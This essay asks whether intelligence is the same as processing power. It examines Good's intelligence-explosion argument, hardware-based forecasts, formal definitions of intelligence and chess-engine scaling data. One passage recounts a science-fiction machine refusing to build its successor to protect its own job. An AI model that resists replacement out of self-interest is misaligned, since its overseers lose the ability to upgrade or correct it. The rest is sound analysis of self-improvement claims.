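# Is intelligence the same as processing power? What games and driving show, and what follows for the intelligence explosion

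## What the claim says and where the intelligence explosion uses it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines that can design machines set off faster and faster improvements, until machines far exceed human ability. The British mathematician Irving John Good named the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). For decades, mainly philosophers, futurists and a few computer scientists discussed it. It is now a practical question because companies use AI systems for part of the research behind the next ones. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that leading firms increasingly talk of having AI do more of that work.

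A common complaint about the intelligence explosion is that it mistakes intelligence for processing power. Computers keep getting faster, and if a faster computer is a more intelligent one, then machines that design faster computers make themselves more intelligent, with no obvious stopping point. According to the complaint, there is no reason to expect an explosion without the assumption that faster means more intelligent. Whether this is fair depends on what proponents have claimed about the link between intelligence and processing power, and they have claimed several different things.

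### Processing capacity and the other inputs

Processing capacity, or compute, is the number of elementary operations a computer can carry out, stated as a rate or a total. Older rates are in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), and newer ones are usually in floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation adds or multiplies two decimal numbers. The total is the rate multiplied by the running time. A machine that performs 10^15 operations per second completes about 8.6 × 10^20 in ten days, and a machine a tenth as fast needs a hundred days to do the same. The rate matters when an answer is needed by a deadline, as in a timed chess game or in traffic, while the total matters more for the cost of building a system.

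Developers build most current AI systems by training, in which a program adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters, until the system's outputs fit a body of examples or earn a high score at some task. Training compute is the computation this process uses. Inference compute is the computation the finished system uses each time somebody runs it, and the user can often increase it by letting the system work longer on a question. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this division early, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He expected factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as any that would fit in a robot, to do the learning once, after which the makers would copy the result into many modest machines. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, relied on the same division when he argued for more data centres in his post *Abundant Intelligence* (2025),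 saying that inference compute runs the models and training compute makes them better.

Data is a separate input from processing power. Moravec's example was Sphinx II, a 1992 speech recogniser that learned from hundreds of hours of recordings made by thousands of volunteers. With a faster chip it would have worked through the recordings sooner, but people would still have had to make them.

Algorithms are also separate from processing power. Finding the frequencies in a signal of a million samples takes about 10^12 multiplications by the direct method. The fast Fourier transform, which rearranges the same sums, takes roughly 2 × 10^7, or 50,000 times fewer. Writers on this subject sometimes conflate algorithms with processing power. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, lists the fast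 Fourier transform among the advances that multiply the "velocity of computation", which he measures in calculations per second per unit of cost. But the transform reduces the number of calculations a task requires without changing how many the computer performs per second.

### Good's argument

Good's reasoning fits into four steps.

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever.
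2. The design of machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could do the same in their turn, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

As Ord points out, Good left the repetition in the fourth step implicit. Neither speed nor the number of operations appears in any of the steps, and a "better" machine could be the same hardware with a better program. Good links capacity to intelligence at three points in the pages around the argument.

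One use is to explain how the first ultraintelligent machine would arise. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that nobody needs a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, then probably "at double the cost, the machine could exhibit ultraintelligence". If the extra money goes on equipment, this is a strong claim, because it means that doubling the machinery is enough to get from an ordinary mind to one beyond any human. Good called it fairly probable but gave no argument for the factor of two.

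Good also considered a difficulty from a science fiction story, in which a machine declines to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that the machine could gradually improve itself beyond recognition "by acquiring new equipment". This answer relies on new hardware where the main argument relies on a new design.

The last is a comparison with the brain. Good expected computers to reach a pulse rate perhaps a million times that of the brain. But he estimated that the human cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections and many working at once. He concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably need massive parallelism as well as speed. He then qualified this by noting that neurons are unreliable, so the brain may perform far more operations than a machine made of reliable parts would need.

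Elsewhere in the paper, Good considers more than capacity. He began from the premise that designers must first understand more about the brain or thought, and he expected the machine to learn by reinforcement from an instructor, much as a child does.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later gave a version that does rest on hardware alone. Hutter (2012) quotes his 1996 formulation in *Can Intelligence Explode?* Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years of research, and that AI systems running on those computers do the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the ones after that take six months, three months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, at which point computing speed would in theory be infinite.

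In this calculation, the researchers become faster, but their quality stays the same. Hutter, a computer scientist, therefore distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. He observes that if an agent and its whole environment speed up together, nobody inside can tell the difference. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation and should decide better, though perhaps only up to a limit set by the available information. Ord makes a similar point about recent economic models, in which the amount of AI research labour equals compute multiplied by the efficiency with which the AI uses it. He calls runaway growth in such a model a "labour explosion" and regards it as a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

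So even the hardware loop can work without the premise that intelligence is processing power, as long as faster or more numerous researchers speed up progress. Critics also dispute that assumption.

### Four claims about capacity and intelligence

The phrase "intelligence is processing power" covers at least four claims, and different evidence would count against each.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would refute it |
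|---|---|---|
| Identity | Intelligence is processing capacity, so that a measurement of one is a measurement of the other | Two systems of equal capacity and unequal intelligence, or a computer that becomes more intelligent when only its program changes |
| Sufficiency | Above some level of capacity, intelligence follows | Machines well above the stated level that still lack it after serious efforts to program or train them |
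| Lawful growth | Intelligence rises with capacity along a regular curve, for instance with its logarithm | Large increases in capacity that bring no gain, or gains so irregular that earlier points do not predict later ones |
| One input among several | Capacity helps, in combination with data, algorithms and experience | Proof that extra capacity never helps, or that the other inputs make no difference |

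The identity claim is the easiest to refute, since one clear counterexample is enough, but refuting it would leave the other three unaffected. The sufficiency claim is hard to test unless its defender names a level in advance, because the defender can otherwise raise the level after every failed prediction. Lawful growth may hold for one method of building AI and fail for the next. The claim that capacity is one input among several fits almost any result, so it is not very informative until someone specifies, in numbers, how much each input contributes and whether more of one can replace another.

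Hutter took this last view, writing that more compute leads to more intelligent decisions only if the decision algorithm uses it well. Many search and planning programs improve steadily with extra time, but in 2012 he thought that algorithms for realistic learning problems levelled off below the best possible performance.

### Computers measured against brains

Critics most often have Moravec and Kurzweil in mind, and both published their calculations. Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs performed similar work. He estimated that the retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he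 calculated that matching its behaviour would take about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. He expected home computers to reach this figure before 2030.

Moravec checked the estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary program used about 16,000 instructions on each position. For chess alone, then, the machine was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and he took the fact that the two players were nearly equal as support for the estimate. The check is weak because he had no independent measurement of Kasparov's efficiency. If Deep Blue had needed only a tenth of the processing power, an efficiency of one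 three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible.

Kurzweil estimated that matching the brain takes 10^16 calculations per second if a program reproduces only what each region does, and 10^19 if it must simulate the individual connections. He expected $1,000 to buy the lower capacity around 2023 and the capacity of ten billion brains around 2049. His higher estimate is 100,000 times Moravec's. Both men reported at the time that computer power was doubling every year, and at that rate the difference moves the date when computers match the brain by nearly 17 years.

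Moravec's and Kurzweil's vocabulary sometimes suggests that they equated intelligence with capacity. Moravec drew a chart of "natural and artificial thinkers" by MIPS and megabytes of memory, and credited a 100-MIPS robot with mental power similar to a housefly's. The variables in Kurzweil's equations are computing power, knowledge of how to build computers, and time. Computing power grows in proportion to the knowledge and the knowledge in proportion to the computing power, which yields exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth becomes doubly exponential. Kurzweil concluded that "nonbiological intelligence" would be billions of times more powerful than the biological kind before mid-century, but since intelligence is not among his variables, that conclusion follows only if capacity can stand in for intelligence.

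Their arguments, however, come closer to the claim that processing power is sufficient. Moravec's chart shows the smallest computer that *could* mimic each creature, but somebody would still have to program it. He believed the programs would come once the hardware allowed them. According to the summary of his chapter *Power and Presence* (1998), the growth of computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. As evidence, he noted that general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, but the machines that AI researchers could afford stayed near 1 MIPS, and the field made little steady progress. After 1990 their power doubled every year, and programs began to read text and recognise speech. The timing supports him, but methods changed in those years too. By his own account, the better text readers of the 1990s learned letter shapes from examples, while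 earlier ones used rules written by hand. Faster machines made that learning practical, so the episode fits the one-input claim at least as well.

Kurzweil acknowledged the gap. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he said it was generally accepted that hardware would match the brain within about twenty years, but "more controversial" whether the software would exist. In his earlier essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he imagined scientists a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's, which suggests he saw intelligence and speed as different things. He dated the singularity, a rupture in history caused by accelerating progress, to 2045. According to AI Impacts in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, that date seems to come largely from hardware trends and a guess at how much computation would transform society. The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated the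 questions more carefully in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), discussing in turn the brain's processing power, when hardware would match it, and how the software might be developed.

### Altman's logarithm

The best-known recent claim that a model's intelligence grows with resources according to a law is in Altman's post *Three Observations* (February 2025). He wrote that intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" used to train and run the model, chiefly training compute, data and inference compute. In symbols, I ≈ a + b log₁₀ R, where I is intelligence, R is the resources, and a and b are constants. Each tenfold increase in R therefore adds b to I. Going from 10 units of resources to 100 adds as much intelligence as going from 1 to 10, but takes ten times as many additional units. Altman based the claim on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's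 performance from compute, data or model size.

The formula is far from equating intelligence with processing power. Data is one of its terms, so a developer who multiplied the chips and kept the data fixed could not rely on it. Altman's second observation weakens the link further. He reported that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months, compared with a doubling every eighteen months for chips under Moore's law. If hardware explains only a small part of that fall, much of the rest probably comes from better methods, and the constants in the formula change from year to year.

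Taken alone, a logarithm also works against an explosion, because steady gains in intelligence require exponentially growing resources. Altman expects the spending to continue because of his third observation, that the economic value of each further step in intelligence rises faster than exponentially. He offered no measurement for this, and he runs a company that depends on such investment. In a later 2025 post, *The Gentle Singularity*, he described the use of AI to speed up AI research as a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. He expected this use of AI to yield better algorithms and new kinds of computing hardware.

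### A scale for playing strength

Altman's formula has no unit for intelligence, which makes it hard to test. Games offer something firmer, at least for skill at one task. The Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, assigns each player a number such that the difference D between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

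A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. A player who leads by 100 rating points has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)), or about 0.64 per game, which comes to about 64 from 100 games. The expected score is 0.5 for players with equal ratings and about 0.91 for a player who leads by 400.

Such a scale makes a claim of lawful growth testable. Suppose a program gains 50 Elo points with every doubling of its computing speed. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, add 500 points, and the faster copy should score about 95% against the original. The program's strength in Elo points rises with the logarithm of speed, as in Altman's formula. The same strength measured as a percentage score against the original flattens out towards 100. Measured as the ratio of points won to points lost, it follows a power of the speed and never flattens. A claim that intelligence grows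 with the logarithm of compute therefore means little without a stated scale.

Hutter gives an extreme case in which perfect chess counts as intelligence 1 and a program improves steadily towards it. On that scale, the program's intelligence doesn't explode. On the scale 1/(1 − I), where I is the original score, it goes to infinity in a finite time, even though both scales rank all players in the same order. Hutter thought the original scale more plausible, because on it a perfect player is a thousand times as intelligent as one rated 0.001, rather than infinitely more intelligent.

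## Definitions of intelligence and the place each gives to processing power

An Elo rating measures skill at one game, but claims about an intelligence explosion concern ability across many tasks. Researchers disagree about how to define this broader ability. Some of their definitions leave out processing power, and others count its use against a system. Experiments can't test whether intelligence is processing power if the definition of intelligence already settles the question.

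### Universal intelligence

The computer scientist Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, worked with Hutter on a formal definition that many later writers take as a starting point. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared definitions by psychologists and condensed them into one phrase: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into mathematics. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment, such as a game or a maze, responds to each action with a new observation and a reward, which is a number indicating how well the agent is doing. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Its universal intelligence is

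Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, described only by how likely it is to take each action after each possible history.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

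A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program can print it. A random string of the same length almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest description halves its weight in the sum, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that takes 20 bits has about a millionth.

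Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. An agent that bets on simple patterns will do well on this measure because simple environments count for most.

Deep Blue scores poorly on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. It earns a high reward at chess, but chess is one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very crude learner that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action. Nine times out of ten the learner takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. Legg and Hutter conclude that this learner is more intelligent than Deep Blue because it can exploit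 simple regularities in almost any environment, although it needs very little computation to choose an action.

Legg and Hutter's formula has no term for computation. Agent and environment take turns, so an agent that thinks for a century before each move scores the same as one that makes the same moves immediately. Legg and Hutter argue that adding a limit on resources to the definition would be "either superfluous, or wrong". It would be superfluous if every real machine has such limits anyway, and wrong if somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, since it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also argue that people would not call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain is smaller.

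Legg and Hutter's 2007 measure of intelligence depends only on how well an agent performs, which makes an example from the philosopher Ned Block awkward for them. Block imagined a machine that converses like a person by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter accept that such a machine would be intelligent if it succeeded in enough environments. They treat the amount of intelligence a program achieves per unit of computation as an important but separate question. In 2012 Hutter asked whether the faster of two programs with identical behaviour is more intelligent. Under the 2007 measure, they are equally intelligent.

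### The ideal agent and its unlimited computer

AIXI, an agent that Hutter had already described in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), has the highest possible universal intelligence. At each step, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far and weights each by its simplicity. It then takes the course of action that would bring the most reward on average. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Hutter also constructed a version that competes only with programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per move. This version needs computing time of the order of t × 2^l, and 2^l is about 10^30 when l is only 100 bits.

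AIXI combines infinite computation with a particular rule for using it, and it still has to learn about its environment from observations, so it does not show that enough processing power is sufficient for intelligence. Hutter remarked that unlimited computation would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because somebody must first define those problems precisely.

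Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that it is hard to build a usable test of universal intelligence because computers can only approximate it. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure the length of descriptions, and Legg and Hutter concede that changing the language can change how agents rank. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. This objection is serious because there is no single score without some set of weights.

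### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that results are the wrong thing to measure, because developers can give a system skill by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited training data. His example was a program with a table of situations and the right response to each. Given a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and copies its response. If the developers can generate unlimited examples, as they can for a video game, the program will eventually play well. But each example covers only situations close to it, so the program is no better prepared for a different game.

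Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn it. Chess skill is therefore evidence of intelligence in humans. When engineers write a chess program, the general ability is theirs. Chollet's distinction resembles the psychologist Raymond Cattell's distinction between fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems, and crystallised intelligence, a person's accumulated knowledge and skills.

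Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. In simplified form, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

The tasks are the scope of the comparison, and value is the importance that the person making the comparison gives each task. Skill is the level the system reaches on a task. Generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1, measures how much of the behaviour needed in the test goes beyond both what the developers built in and the simplest behaviour that would have succeeded during practice. Priors are the share of the solution that the system has at the start. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during practice, measured on the same scale as priors.

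Chollet therefore measures experience in information rather than hours. If one learner masters a course in ten lessons and another needs a hundred, he counts ten lessons for the first, even if that learner sits through the other ninety. These quantities also depend on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly. Chollet offered the formula as a guide for designing tests, and published the first of the ARC-AGI puzzle tests with it.

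He also left out computation. He listed efficiency in computation, time and energy as possible additions, but considered efficiency with information more useful for AI research at the time. A developer can therefore use any amount of computation to get more from the same experience without lowering the system's score.

### Two systems with the same skill

Two hypothetical systems, A and B, practise the same strategy game until each reaches a skill of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. A needs 100 hours of practice and B needs 100,000. Their developers then switch off learning, after which A and B behave identically in every environment.

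A and B tie on Legg and Hutter's measure because the practice took place before the test. If B had finished slightly stronger, at 0.85, and matched A everywhere else, B would be more intelligent by that measure.

To apply Chollet's measure, suppose the game has a value of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and each system starts with priors of 0.1. Suppose also that each hour of practice provides 0.004 of the information in the solution, counting only what the learner has not yet absorbed. A's experience over 100 hours is then 100 × 0.004 = 0.4. B's experience over 100,000 hours is 100,000 × 0.004 = 400, because B absorbs so little that it needs the same lessons repeatedly.

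- A scores 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8.
- B scores 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 400), or about 0.001.

A comes out about 800 times as intelligent as B, and raising B's skill to 0.85 would make almost no difference. The two definitions would disagree much less if the test had included the practice period, because quick learners also score well on Legg and Hutter's measure, and A would have collected rewards while B was still losing.

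Neither calculation depends on the hardware. A could have used a million times as many operations per hour as B without changing any of the scores. Processing power may still be the reason A learned so quickly, since a faster computer can compare more explanations of the same games. If so, it is a cause of A's intelligence, and we would need experiments to measure how strong a cause it is.

### One quantity or many

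Both formulas produce a single number. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) doubt that any such number can be more than a convention. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they criticise what they call the linear model, in which all intelligent beings fall on one scale from less to more intelligent. They point out that predictions of an intelligence explosion sometimes rely on this model, since intelligence cannot grow exponentially unless it is a quantity.

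Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main argument is that a total score for intelligence depends on how much weight each kind of mental task is given. An AI system may score above humans under one reasonable set of weights and below them under another, and they see no fact that could decide between the two. Human vision is one of their examples. Recognising objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it is unclear why this should count towards the same quantity as solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out, however, would exclude a large part of what human minds do.

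They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns not seen in people. An image classifier may be reliable on a huge range of pictures and still make a mistake no human would. They compare such errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high IQ score does not show that a machine has the other abilities that tend to come with it in people.

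Legg and Hutter try to solve this problem with weights, but the weights depend on Occam's razor and on the choice of a programming language. Chollet nearly concedes the point when he calls the value of each task subjective and recommends human abilities as the reference. Still, the argument applies only when each of two systems is better than the other at some tasks. If one system is at least as good at every task and better at some, it ranks higher under any set of positive weights. Good's argument also doesn't require a general scale, because it depends on machines surpassing people at designing machines, an ability researchers could measure separately.

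Human test results are the best evidence that one number can be informative. According to Legg and Hutter's survey of the psychology, people who do well at reasoning also tend to do well at language, spatial thinking and recognising patterns. The psychologist Charles Spearman attributed this to a general factor, which he named g. Many psychologists now place g at the top of a hierarchy, with more specialised abilities below it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel instead follow Howard Gardner, who believes that humans have several separate intelligences, and they call the correlations between abilities poor. Chollet also rejects a universal scale, but treats it as well known that results on all intelligence tests correlate. For humans, then, Chilson and Schwitzgebel probably overstate their case.

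Their case is stronger for machines. Chollet compares g with physical fitness. People who run fast also tend to be better than average at swimming and sit-ups, so a set of sports tests would reveal a general factor. That factor doesn't mean humans can cope with any environment, since no human could survive unaided on Venus. It describes how the members of one population differ on tasks they can all attempt. Legg and Hutter imagine a program made of separate routines for number series, verbal analogies and patterns of shapes. It might earn a respectable IQ but be almost useless for anything else. Finding out whether abilities go together in AI systems as they do in people requires data about AI systems.

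### The no-free-lunch theorem

A more radical objection is that general intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter attribute a version of this objection to Bruce Edmonds, who relied on the no-free-lunch theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, any two optimisation methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems, weighted equally.

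In a simple prediction task, a program sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of zeros and ones and has to predict the third. Each opening pair begins two of the eight possible strings, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, so every rule is right for exactly four of the eight. "Repeat the second digit" does as well as "never repeat the second digit". A faster computer would not help, because the first two digits contain no information about the third.

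Suppose that in the real world the second digit repeats 90% of the time. The first rule is then right in 90% of cases and the second in 10%. The theorem still holds for the average over all eight strings, but that average no longer describes the problems the program is given.

This is essentially Legg and Hutter's reply. They give simple environments more weight than complex ones, so the theorem does not apply to their measure. They allow that a related theorem might limit the intelligence of agents that a computer can run, although they knew of none in 2007. Chollet draws the more modest conclusion that a learner must make assumptions about its world, and that human assumptions suit human surroundings. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest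 remaining point. The theorem thus rules out a method that beats all others on every conceivable problem, but it does not show how wide a range of problems one system could master in a world with stable regularities.

### Where the definitions leave the identity claim

Some definitions rule out the claim that intelligence is processing power, regardless of experimental results. One is Kurzweil's own from 2000, quoted by Legg and Hutter, which defines intelligence as "the ability to use optimally limited resources – including time – to achieve goals". Processing power is one of those resources, so if two machines achieve the same goals, the one that uses less of it is more intelligent by this definition. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view also rules out the claim, because a computer's capacity is a single number and they deny that intelligence can be one.

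| Definition | Effect of using more computation for the same result | Is intelligence processing power? |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | None | Depends on the facts |
| Efficiency in acquiring skill (Chollet) | None | Depends on the facts |
| Best use of limited resources (Kurzweil) | Lowers intelligence | No, by definition |
| Many abilities without a common scale (Chilson and Schwitzgebel) | No single score to change | No, by definition |

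On the first two definitions, machines' scores do not always match their processing power, though in principle they could have. Legg and Hutter's crude learner ranks above Deep Blue, and a program that acts at random scores badly on any computer. On Chollet's measure, a program with its skill built in scores close to zero however fast it runs. These counterexamples refute the claim that intelligence is the same as processing power, but not the claims of sufficiency and lawful growth.

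The choice of definition also affects what a chess result shows about intelligence. If a program wins more games on a faster computer, its universal intelligence rises slightly, because it does better in one of very many environments. Its intelligence in Chollet's sense hardly changes if engineers wrote all of its chess knowledge by hand.

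## Chess: how calculating speed becomes playing strength

A chess program turns computing speed into playing strength by looking further ahead. Most programs combine a search, which works through possible sequences of moves, with an evaluation, which gives each resulting position a number estimating how good it is for one side. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces this design to a 1952 paper by the mathematician Alan Turing. Deep Blue still used it in 1997.

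### How a program looks ahead

Suppose White can play move A or move B, and Black has two replies to each. The program scores the four resulting positions, with higher numbers better for White. The replies to A lead to positions worth 3 and 5, and the replies to B lead to positions worth 2 and 9. Black will pick the reply that is worse for White, so A is worth 3 and B is worth 2. White should therefore play A, even though B could lead to the best position of the four. Programmers call this rule minimax. In a deeper search, the program works back from the final positions to the present one, taking the lowest value wherever Black is to move and the highest wherever White is.

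A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves. Each extra ply (one move by one player) that a program looks ahead therefore multiplies the number of final positions by about 35.

Alpha-beta pruning cuts this work without changing the result. In the example, the program first establishes that A is worth 3. It then finds that Black's first reply to B leads to a position worth 2. It can stop examining B there, because B is worth at most 2 and White can already get 3 from A. Throughout the search, the program keeps two numbers, alpha and beta. Alpha is the lowest value White is already sure of, and beta is the highest value Black will have to allow. The program abandons a line of play as soon as the line's value can no longer fall between them.

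The saving depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If it had looked first at the reply worth 9, it would have had to examine the other one too. If it always tries the best move first, the number of final positions at a depth of d plies falls from 35^d to about 2 × 35^(d/2), roughly the square root. The times below assume 200 million positions a second, the speed of Deep Blue.

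| Depth | Final positions without pruning | Time | With the best possible pruning | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 plies | 1.5 million | 0.008 seconds | 2,449 | 0.00001 seconds |
| 8 plies | 2.3 × 10^12 | 3 hours | 3 million | 0.015 seconds |
| 12 plies | 3.4 × 10^18 | 535 years | 3.7 billion | 18 seconds |

Even with perfect move ordering, each extra ply multiplies the work by about six on average, so a computer twice as fast searches only about two fifths of a ply deeper. Depth grows with the logarithm of speed, and playing strength does too if each ply adds a similar number of Elo points.

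Speed has no effect on strength unless the program uses it to search deeper or evaluate more carefully. Turing's chess algorithm looked two moves ahead, and he had to carry it out by hand. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports that each move took him 15 to 30 minutes and would take a 2017 computer less than five milliseconds. The computer would be at least 180,000 times as fast as Turing but would play the same moves.

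### Deep Blue against Kasparov

Deep Blue beat Kasparov in New York in May 1997 by 3½ points to 2½. IBM had built it from 30 linked computers and 480 chips designed only for chess. Its developers wrote the evaluation by hand with advice from strong players, deciding which features of a position mattered, such as the safety of the king, and how much each should count. In a 1995 paper quoted by Thompson and colleagues, the developers expected every tenfold increase in speed to add about 200 Elo points.

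At tournament pace, a player has about three minutes per move, in which Deep Blue could examine some 36 billion positions. A human master usually considers a few dozen and rarely many more than a hundred, so Kasparov came close to drawing the match while looking at perhaps one position for every few hundred million of Deep Blue's. Masters recognise at a glance which moves deserve attention and never consider most of the others. That recognition may take a lot of processing in the brain, but the processing is used to select positions rather than to go through them one by one.

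According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, people saw the match as especially significant because they associated chess with general AI. The result showed that enough search could make up for much cruder selection in chess. We would need a longer record than one match to tell how much this depended on the machine's speed.

### Sixty years of chess programs

Thompson and colleagues compiled such a record. It runs from 1957, when Alex Bernstein's program played complete games on an IBM mainframe, to 2019, when the program Komodo 13.1 competed in the World Computer Chess Championship. They rated programs by their games against people up to 2006 and by games against other programs after that, since the best ones were by then out of human reach. Over the whole period, ratings rose by an average of 37.6 Elo points a year, while the programs' computing power, measured in positions per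 second, grew by 38% a year. The line that best fits the 31 programs with both figures is

Elo ≈ 1,078 + 242 × log₁₀(computing power)

A program with ten times the computing power therefore tends to be 242 points stronger. The formula accounts for 88% of the variation in ratings (R² = 0.88).

A doubling is about 0.301 of a tenfold step on this scale, so it corresponds to 242 × 0.301, or about 73 rating points. A player who leads by 73 rating points has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−73/400)), or about 0.60 per game. If the line described the effect of speed alone, a program would score about 60 points in 100 games against a copy of itself running at half the speed.

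Thompson and colleagues applied the same method to four other fields.

| Field | Change with ten times the computing power | R² | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 0.88 | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 0.49 | 104 |
| Weather, three days ahead | Temperature error smaller by 0.33 °F | 0.94 | 22 |
| Predicting the shapes of proteins | 6.7 points on a scale of 0 to 100 | 0.87 | 5 |
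| Oil exploration by BP | Drilling success higher by 43 percentage points | 0.85 | 33 |

The last two rows are weak evidence. Hardly any of the roughly 200 papers on proteins reported how much computation the researchers had used, which left five systems. Thompson and colleagues planned to study four oil companies but dropped three, two for lack of data and one because its records looked unreliable. The Go result is based on more programs, and its slope is nearly the same as in chess, but half the variation in strength has causes other than computation.

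In every field, each equal step in performance required multiplying the computing power. Thompson and colleagues conclude that progress will become expensive if chips stop getting cheaper. The computer scientist Edward Felten has used the chess curve to argue against an intelligence explosion.

Thompson and colleagues read the relationship as causal, although two quantities that both rise for sixty years will correlate even if neither affects the other. They have two main reasons. First, specialists in each field have tested the effect directly. Weather forecasters, for example, can run a one-hour calculation for two hours and check whether the forecast improves. Thompson and colleagues note a possible exception in chess after 1997, when spending on hardware fell and developers may have taken less care to prove that extra computing power helped. Second, the owners of these systems spent hundreds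 of millions of dollars on computing power, when they could have let their bills fall with prices.

Thompson and colleagues also compared changes in strength with changes in computing power, which removes the upward trend the two share. In Go, a tenfold increase in computing power still went with a gain of 209 Elo points. In chess the gain fell to 93 points, and computing power explained only 3% of the variation. They call this a strenuous test because programmers may need time to take advantage of new hardware. The typical error in the chess version was nearly 1,800 points, far more than any plausible difference between successive programs, so the check is too noisy to support a firm conclusion.

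### The same program at different speeds

Experiments can avoid the problem of shared trends by changing only the speed. The best source is Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers improve and test over millions of games. The project's page *Useful data* includes a match of 1,000 games between two identical copies. One had a minute for the game plus 0.6 seconds per move, and the other had eight times as long. The copy with more time won 561 games, drew 434 and lost five, a lead of 218 Elo points. Eight times as long is three doublings, so each doubling added about 73 points, the same as in the sixty-year record.

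That agreement is partly luck, because the value of a doubling depends on how the test is set up. In ten-second games, older versions of Stockfish gained roughly 390 Elo points from an eightfold increase in time, or 130 per doubling. A later series matched Stockfish 14, from 2021, against Stockfish 17, from 2024. With eight times as long to think, Stockfish 14 improved its result by 183 points in ten-second games (61 per doubling) and 118 in one-minute games (39 per doubling). Those games started from openings that favour one side, which makes draws rarer. From balanced openings, the gain in one-minute games was only 64 points, or 21 per doubling, because more than nine in ten pairs of games ended level and frequent draws keep the Elo difference small.

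Chess thus has diminishing returns in two senses. Strength rises only with the logarithm of speed, and in practice each doubling of speed also adds fewer points as play improves. No player can do better than perfect play, and most experts believe that a perfect game of chess ends in a draw. The gains may therefore shrink partly because little improvement is left to make, in which case we should not expect the same curve in tasks where performance is further from its limit.

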